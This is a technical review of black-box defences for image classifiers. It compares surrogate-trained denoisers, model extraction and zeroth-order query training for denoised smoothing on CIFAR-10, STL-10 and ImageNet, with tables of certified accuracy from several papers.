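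Results were similar when the hidden ImageNet classifier was a smaller ResNet. With ResNet-34, the surrogate-trained denoiser matched the one fitted to the classifier itself at four of the six radii. With ResNet-18, it kept 89% of the gain at radius 0.5 and 70% at radius 1.0.

Salman and colleagues report whole percentages, and this rounding adds little uncertainty at small radii but a lot at large ones. From rounding alone, the 93% could be anything from 90% to 97%, and the 67% at radius 1.5 could be anything from about 50% to 82%.

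Only the first two rows of the CIFAR-10 column give much evidence about transfer. The apparent recovery at larger radii is almost certainly an illusion. The surrogate-trained system labelled only 21% of ordinary test images correctly at radii 0.75 and 1.0, and only 16% at 1.25 and 1.5, while the fitted system managed 42% or more at every radius. A system that answered "cat" to every image would match the surrogate-trained denoiser's 10% certified accuracy at radius 1.5, because it would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and its vote would always be unanimous.

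These low accuracies on ordinary images also suggest what went wrong at radius 0.5. Certifying that radius requires the right label on at least 97.7% of the noisy copies with σ = 0.25, but only 84% with σ = 0.5. Heavier noise therefore makes the radius easier to reach if the denoiser can handle it, which the surrogate-trained denoisers apparently could not. Salman and colleagues observe that at σ = 0.5 the plain MSE denoiser did better at small radii than the one trained through surrogates. The transferred system would then have had to rely on lighter noise, where radius 0.5 is hard to certify. This explanation is an inference, because their table doesn't list the noise level behind each figure, but it is consistent with the transferred system's higher accuracy on ordinary images at this radius (68%, against 62% for the fitted one).

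### Why the ImageNet result is probably too favourable

Retained gain depends on how good the fitted denoiser is, and the one for ImageNet could have been better. On CIFAR-10, the best fitted denoiser was trained from scratch with the stability loss. On ImageNet, both the fitted and the transferred denoisers had only the shorter fine-tuning. Full training on ImageNet might have widened the gap between them.

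The classifiers were also very alike. All the ImageNet surrogates and targets were ResNets from the same public collection, trained on the same photographs, so the experiment shows that a denoiser can transfer between ResNets of different sizes but gives little evidence about a hidden classifier with a different architecture or training data. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were much more varied and included VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and EfficientNet models as well as relatives of the ResNet-110 target. But Salman and colleagues trained all of them on the same 50,000 pictures with the same recipe, and a commercial provider's model would presumably differ more.

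Every cell in the table is also the best result over several settings, which for CIFAR-10 included three denoiser architectures, four noise levels and a range of optimisers and learning rates. Two cells in the same row can therefore come from different systems, and taking the maximum raises all the figures a little. To make the same selection against a hidden classifier, a defender would need a million queries per candidate denoiser just to certify 100 images with 10,000 noisy copies each.

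Tuning can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues retrained the fitted denoiser for ResNet-110 at a single noise level, using what they describe as the best published set-up, and reached 30.2% at radius 0.5 instead of 41%. With 30.2% as the reference, the retained gain on CIFAR-10 would be 62% instead of 45%. The 62% figure mixes two experiments and shouldn't be taken as a better estimate, but it shows how uncertain the 45% estimate is.

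Finally, retained gain attributes the denoiser's whole effect to the surrogate, including what the denoiser learned in the MSE stage without any classifier. A separate experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, makes it possible to separate these contributions. They trained networks to denoise, enlarge or repair images so that classifiers could recognise them better. They did not study attacks, and they measured plain accuracy on denoised images instead of certified accuracy. Their denoising task used Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on ImageNet, and the surrogate in the table below is ResNet-18.

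| Target classifier | No denoiser | Image loss only | Trained through ResNet-18 | Trained through the target | Retained gain | Retained share of the classifier's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.8% | 68.0% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 96% | 81% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.3% | 69.1% | 71.9% | 72.7% | 93% | 78% |
| DenseNet-121 | 59.7% | 66.4% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 93% | 79% |
| VGG-16 | 46.7% | 60.9% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 86% | 52% |

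The last column measures gains over the denoiser trained on the image loss alone. By this stricter standard, a ResNet surrogate keeps about four fifths of the benefit for other ResNets and for DenseNet, but only about half for VGG-16. The gap between training against the target classifier and training against a surrogate is therefore wider than the usual ratio suggests, and it depends on the pair of classifiers. Salman and colleagues plot their MSE-only results without listing the numbers, so their results can't be corrected the same way.

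Liu and colleagues used the true labels for these results. They also tried a version without labels, which trained the denoiser so that the surrogate gave similar outputs on the denoised and clean images. The benefit from ResNet-18 then disappeared, with ResNet-50 scoring 67.9%, against 68.0% with the image loss alone. They suggest that the noise was too light to leave much room for improvement. The label-free version transferred well when the task was enlarging small images.

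At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues later reached more than twice the accuracy of any of Salman and colleagues' results, using a public diffusion model, a stronger classifier and no surrogate. Hedayatnia and colleagues argue that the stability loss should also help diffusion denoisers, but they consider retraining such a large model with a new loss too expensive to be practical. The surrogate method is most useful when a defender needs a small, fast denoiser, or when no diffusion model exists for the kind of image being classified.

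### Why fine-tuning needed one surrogate and training from scratch needed 14

On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues varied the number of surrogates. When they fine-tuned an MSE denoiser, a single Wide-ResNet surrogate worked about as well for the hidden ResNet-110 as all 14 surrogates. Training from scratch with the stability loss required all 14 for good results, especially at high noise levels. They don't explain the difference.

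A likely explanation is that the stability loss never compares the denoised image with the original. The loss is low for any output that the surrogate labels correctly, even if it looks nothing like the photograph and another classifier would get it wrong. Each additional surrogate rules out some of these outputs. A denoiser already trained to reproduce clean images starts close to an output that nearly all classifiers label correctly, and a short fine-tuning with a small learning rate doesn't change it much. Heavy noise destroys more of the original image and leaves the denoiser more freedom in filling it in, which would explain why the number of surrogates mattered most under heavy noise.

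An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this account. They trained one network with the image loss, then added a second network after it, trained only to help ResNet-18, with nothing keeping its output close to the clean image. On the denoising task, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.4% for ResNet-50 and from 66.4% to 68.4% for DenseNet-121, but fell from 60.9% to 40.3% for VGG-16, lower than with no denoiser. A defender who had tested the system only on DenseNet-121 would have wrongly concluded that it was safe to reuse. Liu and colleagues also attribute the weaker transfer to the missing image loss.

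The same reasoning may account for the odd look of some denoised images. In an example from Salman and colleagues, the MSE denoiser restores a noisy elephant image (σ = 1.0) more naturally than the denoiser fine-tuned through ResNet-18, which leaves strange artifacts. Yet the fine-tuned one gives higher certified accuracy. This suggests that it adds patterns that classifiers respond to, as an attacker does, but that push the classifier towards the right label. Attack patterns computed for one classifier often fool others, so helpful patterns may carry over too. The improvement on hidden classifiers implies that at least some do. However, nobody in these experiments tested the artifacts separately, and they could also be a harmless by-product of training without an image loss.

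Liu and colleagues tested why such changes carry over. They took enlarged images that ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 had both mislabelled in the same way, and moved each image in the direction that a network trained through ResNet-18 would have changed it. ResNet-18's label changed after an average distance of 14.1 and ResNet-50's after 16.5. In a random direction, both distances were about 34. A correction aimed at ResNet-18 therefore also changed ResNet-50's label in about half the distance that a random change needed. The test covers only images on which the two models had made the same mistake, so it probably overstates how similar they are in general.

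Giving the classifier's loss more weight can add artifacts without improving accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added this loss to the image loss with a small weight, ResNet-18's accuracy on denoised images rose from 61.9% to 64.4%, with almost no loss of image quality. Increasing the weight tenfold raised accuracy to 65.1%. Another tenfold increase lowered it to 64.3%, and extra textures became visible in the images.

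### Building a surrogate when no public model fits

Public stand-in classifiers are plentiful for everyday photographs, but a hidden classifier may sort tissue samples or faults in circuit boards, and the defender may not know enough about it to choose a stand-in. The defender can instead build one by model extraction, sending images to the hidden classifier, recording its outputs, and training a copy to reproduce them. Attackers normally use this technique to steal models.

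In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Nayak, Khatri and colleagues used a stand-in classifier for a defender who has neither the real classifier's weights nor its training images. They trained an image generator on unrelated pictures until it produced synthetic images that the hidden classifier labelled with high confidence. They then trained the stand-in to imitate the hidden classifier's outputs on those images.

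The defence is a purifier with two parts. The first is a filter that separates an image's coarse structure from its fine detail using a wavelet transform, which describes an image as a sum of small patterns at different scales. Attacks mostly corrupt the fine detail, especially its fainter components, so the filter keeps all of the coarse structure but only the strongest part of the detail (16% for CIFAR-10). Nayak and colleagues chose this percentage by checking how often the hidden classifier's predictions on filtered images matched those on the originals.

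The filter also removes detail that the classifier needs, and a second network, which they call a regenerator, tries to restore it. They trained the regenerator D through the frozen surrogate S with the loss

L = −cos(S(D(u)), S(x)) + KL(S(D(u_a)), S(D(u))) + ‖D(u) − x‖₁ + ‖D(u_a) − x‖₁

Here x is a synthetic image, u is its filtered version, and u_a is the filtered version of an attacked copy. The cosine term rewards similar surrogate outputs on the restored and original images, much like the stability loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the surrogate's class probabilities differ between the restored attacked image and the restored clean one. The last two terms keep both restored images close to the original.

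No single part of this loss was enough. With the KL term alone, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell to 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes, probably because a regenerator can make this term zero by returning the same picture for every input. The cosine term alone, or the image terms alone, added almost nothing to the filter's own protection. The full loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.0% with the filter alone to 50.6%.

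The hidden classifier in these tests was AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The attacker also worked by extraction, querying the whole defended system, training a copy of it, and computing attacks on the copy. The defence raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.7% to 50.6% when the copy was a half-size AlexNet, and from 8.6% to 40.6% when it was a full AlexNet. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82.6% to 73.8%. On SVHN, a benchmark of house-number photographs, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than 4. It also helped a larger hidden classifier, ResNet-34, though clean accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points.

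Nayak and colleagues then varied the architecture of both the defender's surrogate and the attacker's copy. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Defender's surrogate | Attacker copies with half-size AlexNet | Attacker copies with AlexNet | Attacker copies with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 40.6% | 29.5% |
| AlexNet | 48.5% | 36.9% | 28.4% |
| Half-size AlexNet | 47.8% | 35.4% | 26.8% |

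Giving the surrogate the same architecture as the hidden classifier didn't help. ResNet-18 did slightly better than AlexNet in every column, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to larger networks making more accurate copies. The attacker's choice of copy mattered far more, since accuracy fell by about 20 points from the weakest copy to the strongest. A still better copy would presumably lower accuracy further, so these figures are more useful for comparing surrogates than for judging how safe the system is.

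They also extracted a surrogate from top labels alone, without confidence scores. Against the half-size AlexNet attacker, accuracy was 51.0% under AutoAttack and 72.5% on clean images, compared with 50.6% and 73.8% with confidence scores. This is encouraging for services that return a single label per image, where zeroth-order gradients work poorly. A defender could also use an extracted surrogate to fine-tune a Gaussian denoiser and then certify the result on the hidden classifier, but Nayak and colleagues did not test this.

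A defender who has a few real training images is in a better position. Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022), in *DE-CROP*, found that the certified accuracy of ordinary denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply as they cut the training set from all the images to 1% of them. To enlarge a small set, they altered each image just enough to change the classifier's label, then created more images whose classifier outputs lay between those of the original and the altered version. They trained the denoiser so that the classifier responded to denoised versions of all these images much as it did to the originals. Certified accuracy improved considerably, and they report similar results when the classifier was hidden.

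Extraction requires many queries to the hidden classifier, which a public surrogate avoids. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that extracting even a classifier of handwritten digits takes a very large number of queries. Nayak and colleagues' method needs more queries to choose how much detail to keep, because the defender has to test up to 50 percentages on both clean and attacked images. With a hypothetical but modest set of 10,000 synthetic images, this step alone would take up to a million queries.

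The provider may also object, because a customer's extraction queries look just like a thief's. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes defences that corrupt a model's outputs to spoil any copy trained on them. Attackers respond by averaging the outputs over several altered versions of each image, which multiplies the number of queries again. A defender who has an agreement with the provider would do better to ask for clean scores or a few thousand training images.

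*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that an extracted surrogate can be accurate enough to be useful and still fail to reproduce the original's exact decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different labels. This matters most for denoised images that fall close to that boundary. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) gives an example from watermarking, where an owner trains a model to give chosen labels to a secret set of unusual inputs. Extracted copies agreed closely with the original on ordinary data, but on the secret inputs they matched the chosen labels no more often than chance, for every dataset and type of model tested. The copies had learned nothing about regions that the queries never reached. It would therefore be sensible, though it has not been tested here, to include noisy images that have already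 been denoised among the extraction queries, since the surrogate has to resemble the original on those images.

### Rules for choosing surrogates

The evidence is thin in places, but it supports some practical advice:

1. Start from a denoiser trained with MSE and fine-tune it through one accurate surrogate. Training from scratch with the stability loss is worth considering only with a large and varied set of surrogates, and even then it did badly at heavy noise.
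2. Match the kind of image before the list of classes. Liu and colleagues trained a denoiser through a classifier for half of ImageNet's classes, and accuracy on the other half rose from 68.0% to 69.4%, close to the 69.7% from a denoiser trained on that half. A surrogate for photographs of animals may therefore serve a hidden classifier of vehicles, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to serve a classifier of X-rays.
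3. Prefer an accurate surrogate to one that merely shares the hidden classifier's supposed architecture.
4. Keep the surrogate's weights fixed. When Liu and colleagues let a ResNet-18 surrogate adapt during training on the enlargement task, accuracy on ResNet-50 fell from 66.7% to 62.4%.
5. Rehearse the transfer on public classifiers that took no part in training, and include at least one from a different family. This costs no queries to the hidden classifier, and a VGG model would have exposed the failure that DenseNet concealed.
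6. Compare the result with the plain MSE denoiser on the hidden classifier itself, by counting how often the labels of clean and denoised images agree. With 500 typical images this takes 1,500 queries for the two denoisers together, which is enough to reveal a collapse, though not to separate denoisers that differ by a point or two. If fine-tuning has brought no improvement, the MSE denoiser is the safer one to reuse.
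7. Extract a surrogate only when no public model passes these checks and the provider permits it. If the query budget is large enough for extraction, it may also be large enough to train the denoiser on the hidden classifier's answers directly.

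## Training with nothing but queries to the model

A defender without a suitable stand-in can train the denoiser on the hidden classifier itself, using zeroth-order gradient estimates from its class scores. This requires no knowledge of the classifier's architecture or training data, but it takes a very large number of queries.

### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Let z = D(x + δ) be a denoised image and ℓ(z) = CE(F(z), f(x)) its stability loss. One query gives ℓ(z), because the loss depends only on the classifier's probability for the target label f(x). The defender can't see the gradient g, which measures how fast the loss changes with each of the image's d pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

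The coordinate-wise estimate measures these slopes one at a time. The defender raises a single pixel value by a small step μ, queries the classifier again, and divides the change in the loss by μ:

a = sum over i = 1 to d of [ℓ(z + μe_i) − ℓ(z)]/μ · e_i

Here e_i is 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere. The estimate takes d + 1 queries, one for z and one for each pixel value. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a squared error of order dμ², which is negligible when the step μ is small.

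The random-direction estimate changes all the pixel values at once, along q random directions u_1 to u_q, each of length 1:

a = (1/q) · sum over i = 1 to q of (d/μ)[ℓ(z + μu_i) − ℓ(z)] · u_i

This takes only q + 1 queries, and the defender can choose a q far below d. When μ is very small, the change in loss divided by μ is the slope along u, which equals u · g, so each term of the sum is d(u · g)u. The average of (u · g)u over all directions is g/d, and multiplying by d gives g, so the estimate is correct on average.

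A single estimate can still be far off. The squared length of d(u · g)u is d²(u · g)², which averages d‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of g leaves an average squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖², and using q independent directions divides it by q:

average of ‖a − g‖² = ((d − 1)/q) · ‖g‖²

With 192 directions on a CIFAR-10 picture, (d − 1)/q is about 16, so the error is typically four times as long as the gradient. Even with 3,072 directions, which take as many queries as the coordinate-wise estimate, the error would be as long as the gradient. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019), Berahas, Cao and colleagues likewise found that random directions need at least d samples to match coordinate-wise accuracy, and concluded that they offer no advantage in standard optimisation.

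An invented example with two pixel values compares the coordinate-wise and random-direction estimates. Let z = (0.6, 0.4), with a loss of 0.5000 and μ = 0.01. Raising the first value by μ lowers the loss to 0.4970, and raising the second by μ increases it to 0.5010, so the coordinate-wise estimate is (−0.3, 0.1), from three queries. A step of μ along the direction (0.6, 0.8) lowers the loss to 0.4990, a slope of −0.1. The random-direction estimate is therefore 2 × (−0.1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.12, −0.16), and its second number has the wrong sign. The perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) gives (−0.48, 0.36), and the average of the two random-direction estimates is exactly (−0.3, 0.1). Independent random directions are rarely perpendicular, so their errors seldom cancel like this.

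### From the image back to the weights

The estimate a shows how the denoised image z should change, but training has to change the denoiser's weights θ. The defender owns the denoiser and can compute ∂z/∂θ exactly, and so only has to replace g with a in the chain rule.

Storing ∂z/∂θ in full would take a table with a row for every weight and a column for every pixel value. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by treating a as a fixed list of numbers, multiplying it with the denoised image to get a single number, and differentiating that number with ordinary backpropagation:

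∂ℓ/∂θ ≈ ∂/∂θ [a · D(x + δ)]

Suppose raising one weight by 1 would change the two pixel values in the example by 0.5 and −1.0. The slope of the loss for that weight is then −0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = −0.25, so training increases the weight. The same calculation gives the slope for every other weight without further queries. The number of queries therefore depends on the size of the image, not the size of the denoiser, which may have hundreds of thousands of weights.

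### Why the direct method fails and compression helps

Zhang and colleagues first applied this method to a DnCNN denoiser in front of a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, and called the result ZO-DS. With 192 random directions per image, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 5.06%, compared with 30.22% for the same set-up with true gradients. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 71.80% to 44.81%. Zhang and colleagues considered coordinate-wise estimates impractical because they would have needed 3,073 queries per image on every pass.

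Their solution, ZO-AE-DS, reduces the number of slopes to estimate. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training then runs as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on clean images to reproduce its input. For CIFAR-10 the encoder turns 3,072 pixel values into 192 numbers.
2. Freeze the decoder and attach it to the hidden classifier. Together they form a new black box that takes 192 numbers and returns class scores.
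3. Put the denoiser and the encoder in front of this black box. Train both with a weighted sum of the MSE and stability losses, using 193 queries per image to estimate the 192 slopes of the stability loss.

The decoder stays in the finished system, so the classifier still receives an ordinary image. The table lists Zhang and colleagues' results at radius 0.5. The typical errors come from the formula above and are given as multiples of the gradient's length.

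| Method | Slopes to estimate | Directions per image | Typical error | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-DS | 3,072 | 20 random | 12.4 | 0.60% |
| ZO-DS | 3,072 | 100 random | 5.5 | 4.78% |
| ZO-DS | 3,072 | 192 random | 4.0 | 5.06% |
| ZO-AE-DS | 192 | 20 random | 3.1 | 17.85% |
| ZO-AE-DS | 192 | 100 random | 1.4 | 24.28% |
| ZO-AE-DS | 192 | 192 random | 1.0 | 27.84% |
| ZO-AE-DS | 192 | 192 coordinate-wise | near 0 | 35.50% |
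| Autoencoder, true gradients | none | none | 0 | 38.50% |

Certified accuracy rises at every step as the error shrinks. Each error is for a single image, and the errors partly cancel over a batch, so training makes some progress even when they are larger than the gradient.

With the autoencoder, estimated gradients reach a final 35.50%, 3 points below the 38.50% that true gradients reach with the same autoencoder. With VGG-16 as the hidden classifier, the gap is only 0.21 points (34.39% against 34.60%). The 35.50% is still higher than the 30.22% for true gradients without an autoencoder, because the autoencoder itself improves the system. Zhang and colleagues attribute this improvement to extra smoothing of the image.

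Cutting the code from 192 numbers to 96 would nearly halve the number of queries. With true gradients, this lowered certified accuracy by only 1.4 points, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with estimated gradients.

### What happens on larger images

Compression becomes harder as images grow. On STL-10, a benchmark of 96-by-96-pixel pictures in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues protected a ResNet-18 using an autoencoder that compressed each image's 27,648 pixel values to 576 numbers. With gradients estimated from queries, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 9.58% without the autoencoder and 26.70% with it. True gradients raised these figures to 21.61% and 34.85%. With the autoencoder, the gap between estimated and true gradients was about 8 points, compared with 3 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images was 45.67%, well below the undefended classifier's 76.6%.

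Another test used a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with 38,472 training images and 1,500 test images. The encoder compressed 150,528 pixel values into 1,152 numbers, a ratio of about 130 to 1, compared with 16 to 1 on CIFAR-10. With estimated gradients and the autoencoder, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43.13%. It was 53.60% with true gradients and the autoencoder, and 68.87% with true gradients and no autoencoder. About 15 of the 26 points lost therefore come from the compression and 10 from the gradient estimates. The autoencoder had helped on smaller images, but here it discarded detail the classifier needed.

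In *DeepZero*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed the autoencoder. They first trained the denoiser with the MSE loss, then estimated slopes for its weights instead of its output pixels. To choose which weights to adjust, they used a pruning method that scores each weight by its effect on training. The method discarded almost all weights outside the first and last layers, so they adjusted only the last layer. They tested this approach on the ten-class subset with a ResNet-50 as the hidden classifier and 1,152 queries per estimate, the same number as ZO-AE-DS.

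| Certified radius | ZO-AE-DS | DeepZero | True gradients, no autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary images) | 63.60% | 86.02% | 89.33% |
| 0.25 | 52.80% | 76.61% | 81.67% |
| 0.5 | 43.13% | 61.80% | 68.87% |
| 0.75 | 32.73% | 43.05% | 49.80% |

DeepZero recovers most of the loss, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that recovery comes from the queries. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report a result for the denoiser before fine-tuning. Since adjusting one layer changes a denoiser only modestly, the MSE stage may account for much of the 61.80%.

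### Does pre-training the denoiser hurt?

DeepZero's success is surprising because Zhang and colleagues had found that pre-training the denoiser made query training worse. On CIFAR-10, ZO-AE-DS reached 35.50% at radius 0.5 and 72.23% on ordinary images when they trained the denoiser from scratch, but only 26.26% and 59.74% when they fine-tuned an MSE denoiser. They suggest that a pre-trained denoiser easily gets stuck in a poor local optimum, where small changes no longer reduce the loss even though a better solution exists.

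However, the two training schedules also differed in other ways. Training from scratch took 600 passes through the data with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Fine-tuning took 200 passes at a hundredth of that rate and used only the stability loss, so the pre-trained denoiser may not have changed enough. Salman and colleagues' best fitted denoiser for CIFAR-10 also came from training from scratch, so the pattern is not limited to estimated gradients.

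The evidence against pre-training is therefore limited to small images and to a system with an autoencoder. On larger images and without an autoencoder, DeepZero's 90 passes of MSE training and 20 passes of fine-tuning worked much better than ZO-AE-DS. A defender with a limited query budget should still start from a pre-trained denoiser, because MSE training uses no queries.

### Do RDUNet's higher scores hold up?

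In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser* (2023), Verma and colleagues replaced DnCNN with RDUNet. This network shrinks the image in four steps and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the narrow middle. Their ZO-RUDS method uses random directions and no autoencoder, while ZO-AE-RUDS uses an autoencoder and coordinate-wise estimates. At radius 0.5, they report 38.31% for ZO-RUDS and 42.90% for ZO-AE-RUDS on CIFAR-10, and 40.32% and 47.31% on STL-10. These are the highest scores for query training on either dataset, and several exceed what Zhang and colleagues reached with true gradients, but there are good reasons to doubt them.

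Much of the gain comes from changing the training loss. Verma and colleagues add two terms to cross-entropy. One rewards similar class scores on clean and denoised images, and the other brings the classifier's "features" for the two sets of images closer together. An ordinary API doesn't return these features if they are activations inside the network. If they are the final class scores, the API must still return all of them. With cross-entropy alone, ZO-AE-RUDS reached 36.01% at radius 0.5, within a point of Zhang and colleagues' 35.50%. The term comparing class scores added roughly a point of ordinary accuracy, and the feature term accounted for most of the remaining gain.

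Some scores also fall as the number of queries rises. The table shows ZO-AE-RUDS on CIFAR-10.

| Query directions listed | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.59% | 51.34% | 39.01% | 30.23% |
| 100 | 76.34% | 62.46% | 44.29% | 30.22% |
| 192 | 79.87% | 61.32% | 42.90% | 23.21% |

More queries should make the gradient estimate more accurate, so a drop of 7 points at radius 0.75 is hard to explain. It is also unclear how a coordinate-wise estimate could use 20 directions, since it needs one for every number in the code. The paper's formula changes each number both up and down, which takes two queries per number, so "192" would mean 384 queries per image, about twice as many as ZO-AE-DS.

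The baselines Verma and colleagues report also differ from the originals. At radius 0.75, Zhang and colleagues reported 18.18% for the autoencoder system with true gradients and 16.37% with estimated ones, while Verma and colleagues give 32.19% and 12.45% for the same two methods. Query training therefore reaches 90% of the true-gradient score in Zhang's paper but 39% in Verma's, which makes Verma's improvement on query training look larger. The noise level in Verma's paper is also uncertain. The paper states a variance of 0.25, which means σ = 0.5, but lists σ = 0.5 as a separate experiment with lower scores, so the main results probably used σ = 0.25.

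They attribute the direct method's success to RDUNet making the gradients less variable. They measured gradient variance at about a third of DnCNN's, which by the error formula is equivalent to about tripling the queries. But with DnCNN, increasing the queries from 20 to 192 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 only from 0.60% to 5.06%, so it's doubtful that a further threefold improvement would raise it to 38.31%. A denoiser that preserves fine detail may well help, particularly on larger images. For a service that returns only class scores, though, the 36% result is a safer guide than the 43% one.

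### 5.8 billion queries

Training ZO-AE-DS on CIFAR-10 uses 50,000 images, 193 queries per image and 600 passes through the data, or about 5.8 billion queries in total. The defender can't reuse answers from earlier passes, because each pass adds fresh noise to the images and the denoiser has changed. Using 20 random directions instead would reduce the total to 630 million queries but would lower certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 35.50% to 17.85%.

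This was practical for Zhang and colleagues because the "hidden" classifier ran on their own hardware. One pass took about 29 minutes on a single GPU, compared with one minute for true gradients without an autoencoder, so 600 passes would take 12 days instead of 10 hours. With a remote service answering 100 queries per second, the same training would take nearly two years, and the queries would also cost money.

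DeepZero needs fewer passes: its 20 passes took about 0.9 billion queries if it used the same 38,472 training images. Chen and colleagues also save computing time by reusing the output of the denoiser's unchanged layers, but this doesn't reduce the number of queries because the classifier still has to process every altered image.

Labeling 100 versions of each of 50,000 images with the hidden classifier would take 5 million queries, less than a thousandth of ZO-AE-DS's total. That may be too few to copy a complicated model accurately, but a defender who can make enough queries for query-only training can almost certainly make enough to extract a surrogate first.

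### What changes when the classifier returns less

The classifiers in these experiments were local models that returned precise scores and accepted images with fractional pixel values. A real service may round both. In the two-pixel example, the three losses were computed from target-label probabilities of 0.6065, 0.6084 and 0.6059. A service that rounds to two decimals would return 0.61 every time, so the estimated gradient would be zero.

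A larger step makes the differences visible again, but it measures the slope less accurately where the loss curves. Berahas and colleagues put both effects into one bound. If the measured loss can be wrong by up to r and L limits how fast its slope changes, the error of the coordinate-wise estimate is at most

√d · (Lμ/2 + 2r/μ)

The bound is smallest at μ = 2√(r/L), where it equals 2√(dLr). Losing two decimal places makes r a hundred times larger, so this minimum becomes ten times larger.

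Uploading images causes a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues used a step of 0.005. Spread in a random direction over 3,072 pixel values, that step changes a typical value by about 0.02 of a brightness level. If the service accepts only whole levels, rounding removes most of these changes and turns the rest into a full level. Changing one pixel value at a time is more practical, since 0.005 is slightly more than one level.

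If the service returns only the top label, small steps almost never change it, so the method fails in this form. The defender could instead make many noisy copies of the denoised image and measure how often the label matches the target, because this share changes smoothly. But distinguishing a share of 90% from one of 91% takes about 7,000 copies at each of the two points, so measuring all 193 points that precisely would take about 1.3 million queries for one image in one pass.

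Training could tolerate noisier measurements than that. The 2020 primer by Liu and colleagues shows that a single query per direction gives a correct gradient, on average, for a smoothed version of the loss, but notes that the estimate's high variance makes it uncommon in practice. None of these denoiser experiments used labels alone. For a service that returns only labels, an extracted surrogate is the more realistic choice, since Nayak and colleagues' extraction worked almost as well with only top labels.

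### Can newer methods reduce the cost?

Research on zeroth-order training has grown quickly since 2023. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that its main use is now fine-tuning large models without backpropagation to save memory. In that case, unlike with an API-only classifier, the developer owns the model and a query takes only computing time. Of ten recent methods they list, six address only this use, and they judge that just one properly weighs lower variance against the extra queries it requires. They also report that most of the fine-tuning methods they tested lost a lot of accuracy when the new task did not resemble the model's original training, which suggests that training a denoiser from scratch could be difficult.

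They recommend searching in a small subspace of r directions within the full d-dimensional space. This reduces the variance from order d to order r, but the estimate then contains only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random subspace of 192 directions would capture on average a sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. The estimate would point about as far from the true gradient as the one ZO-DS made with 192 random directions. A subspace therefore helps only if it contains most of the gradient. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this is common for the weights of large networks, but not for the pixels of denoised images. The autoencoder can be seen as a learned alternative, because it keeps the directions in which real images vary. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (2026) develops the subspace idea further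 for training network weights.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) reuses old queries by combining the results of several previous steps with the new ones. Its algorithm compares each loss with the average of all the stored losses, so it doesn't need a separate query at the unchanged point. Old results remain useful when the weights move only slightly between steps. They would help little in ZO-AE-DS, which estimates a new gradient for every image and noise draw. They suit DeepZero better because it estimates slopes for the same weights throughout. Adding this reuse to DeepZero might considerably reduce its 0.9 billion queries, but neither paper tests the combination.

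Liu and colleagues also propose training a diffusion model to clean up noisy gradient estimates, much as diffusion models clean up noisy images, but this is only a proposal so far. None of these newer methods has a certified-accuracy result for a denoiser in front of a hidden classifier, so DeepZero remains the best evidence that query training can work on large images.

### Queries or a surrogate?

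Salman and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both protected a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, so their results can be roughly compared. The table below compares the surrogate-trained denoiser with ZO-AE-DS. The last two columns give each method's gain as a share of the fitted denoiser's gain. The results for the fitted denoiser and for no denoiser come from Salman and colleagues.

| Certified radius | Surrogate | Queries | Fitted | Surrogate's share of gain | Queries' share of gain |
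|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 54.87% | 56% | 78% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35.50% | 41% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 16.37% | 28% | 54% | 58% |

Query training does better at every radius. The two methods nearly tie at 0.75, but on ordinary images the query-trained system was right 72% of the time and the surrogate-trained one only 21%. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either method. Salman and colleagues chose the best of several noise levels and denoisers for each radius, while Zhang and colleagues used one setting throughout. But ZO-AE-DS benefits from its autoencoder, which a surrogate-trained denoiser could also use.

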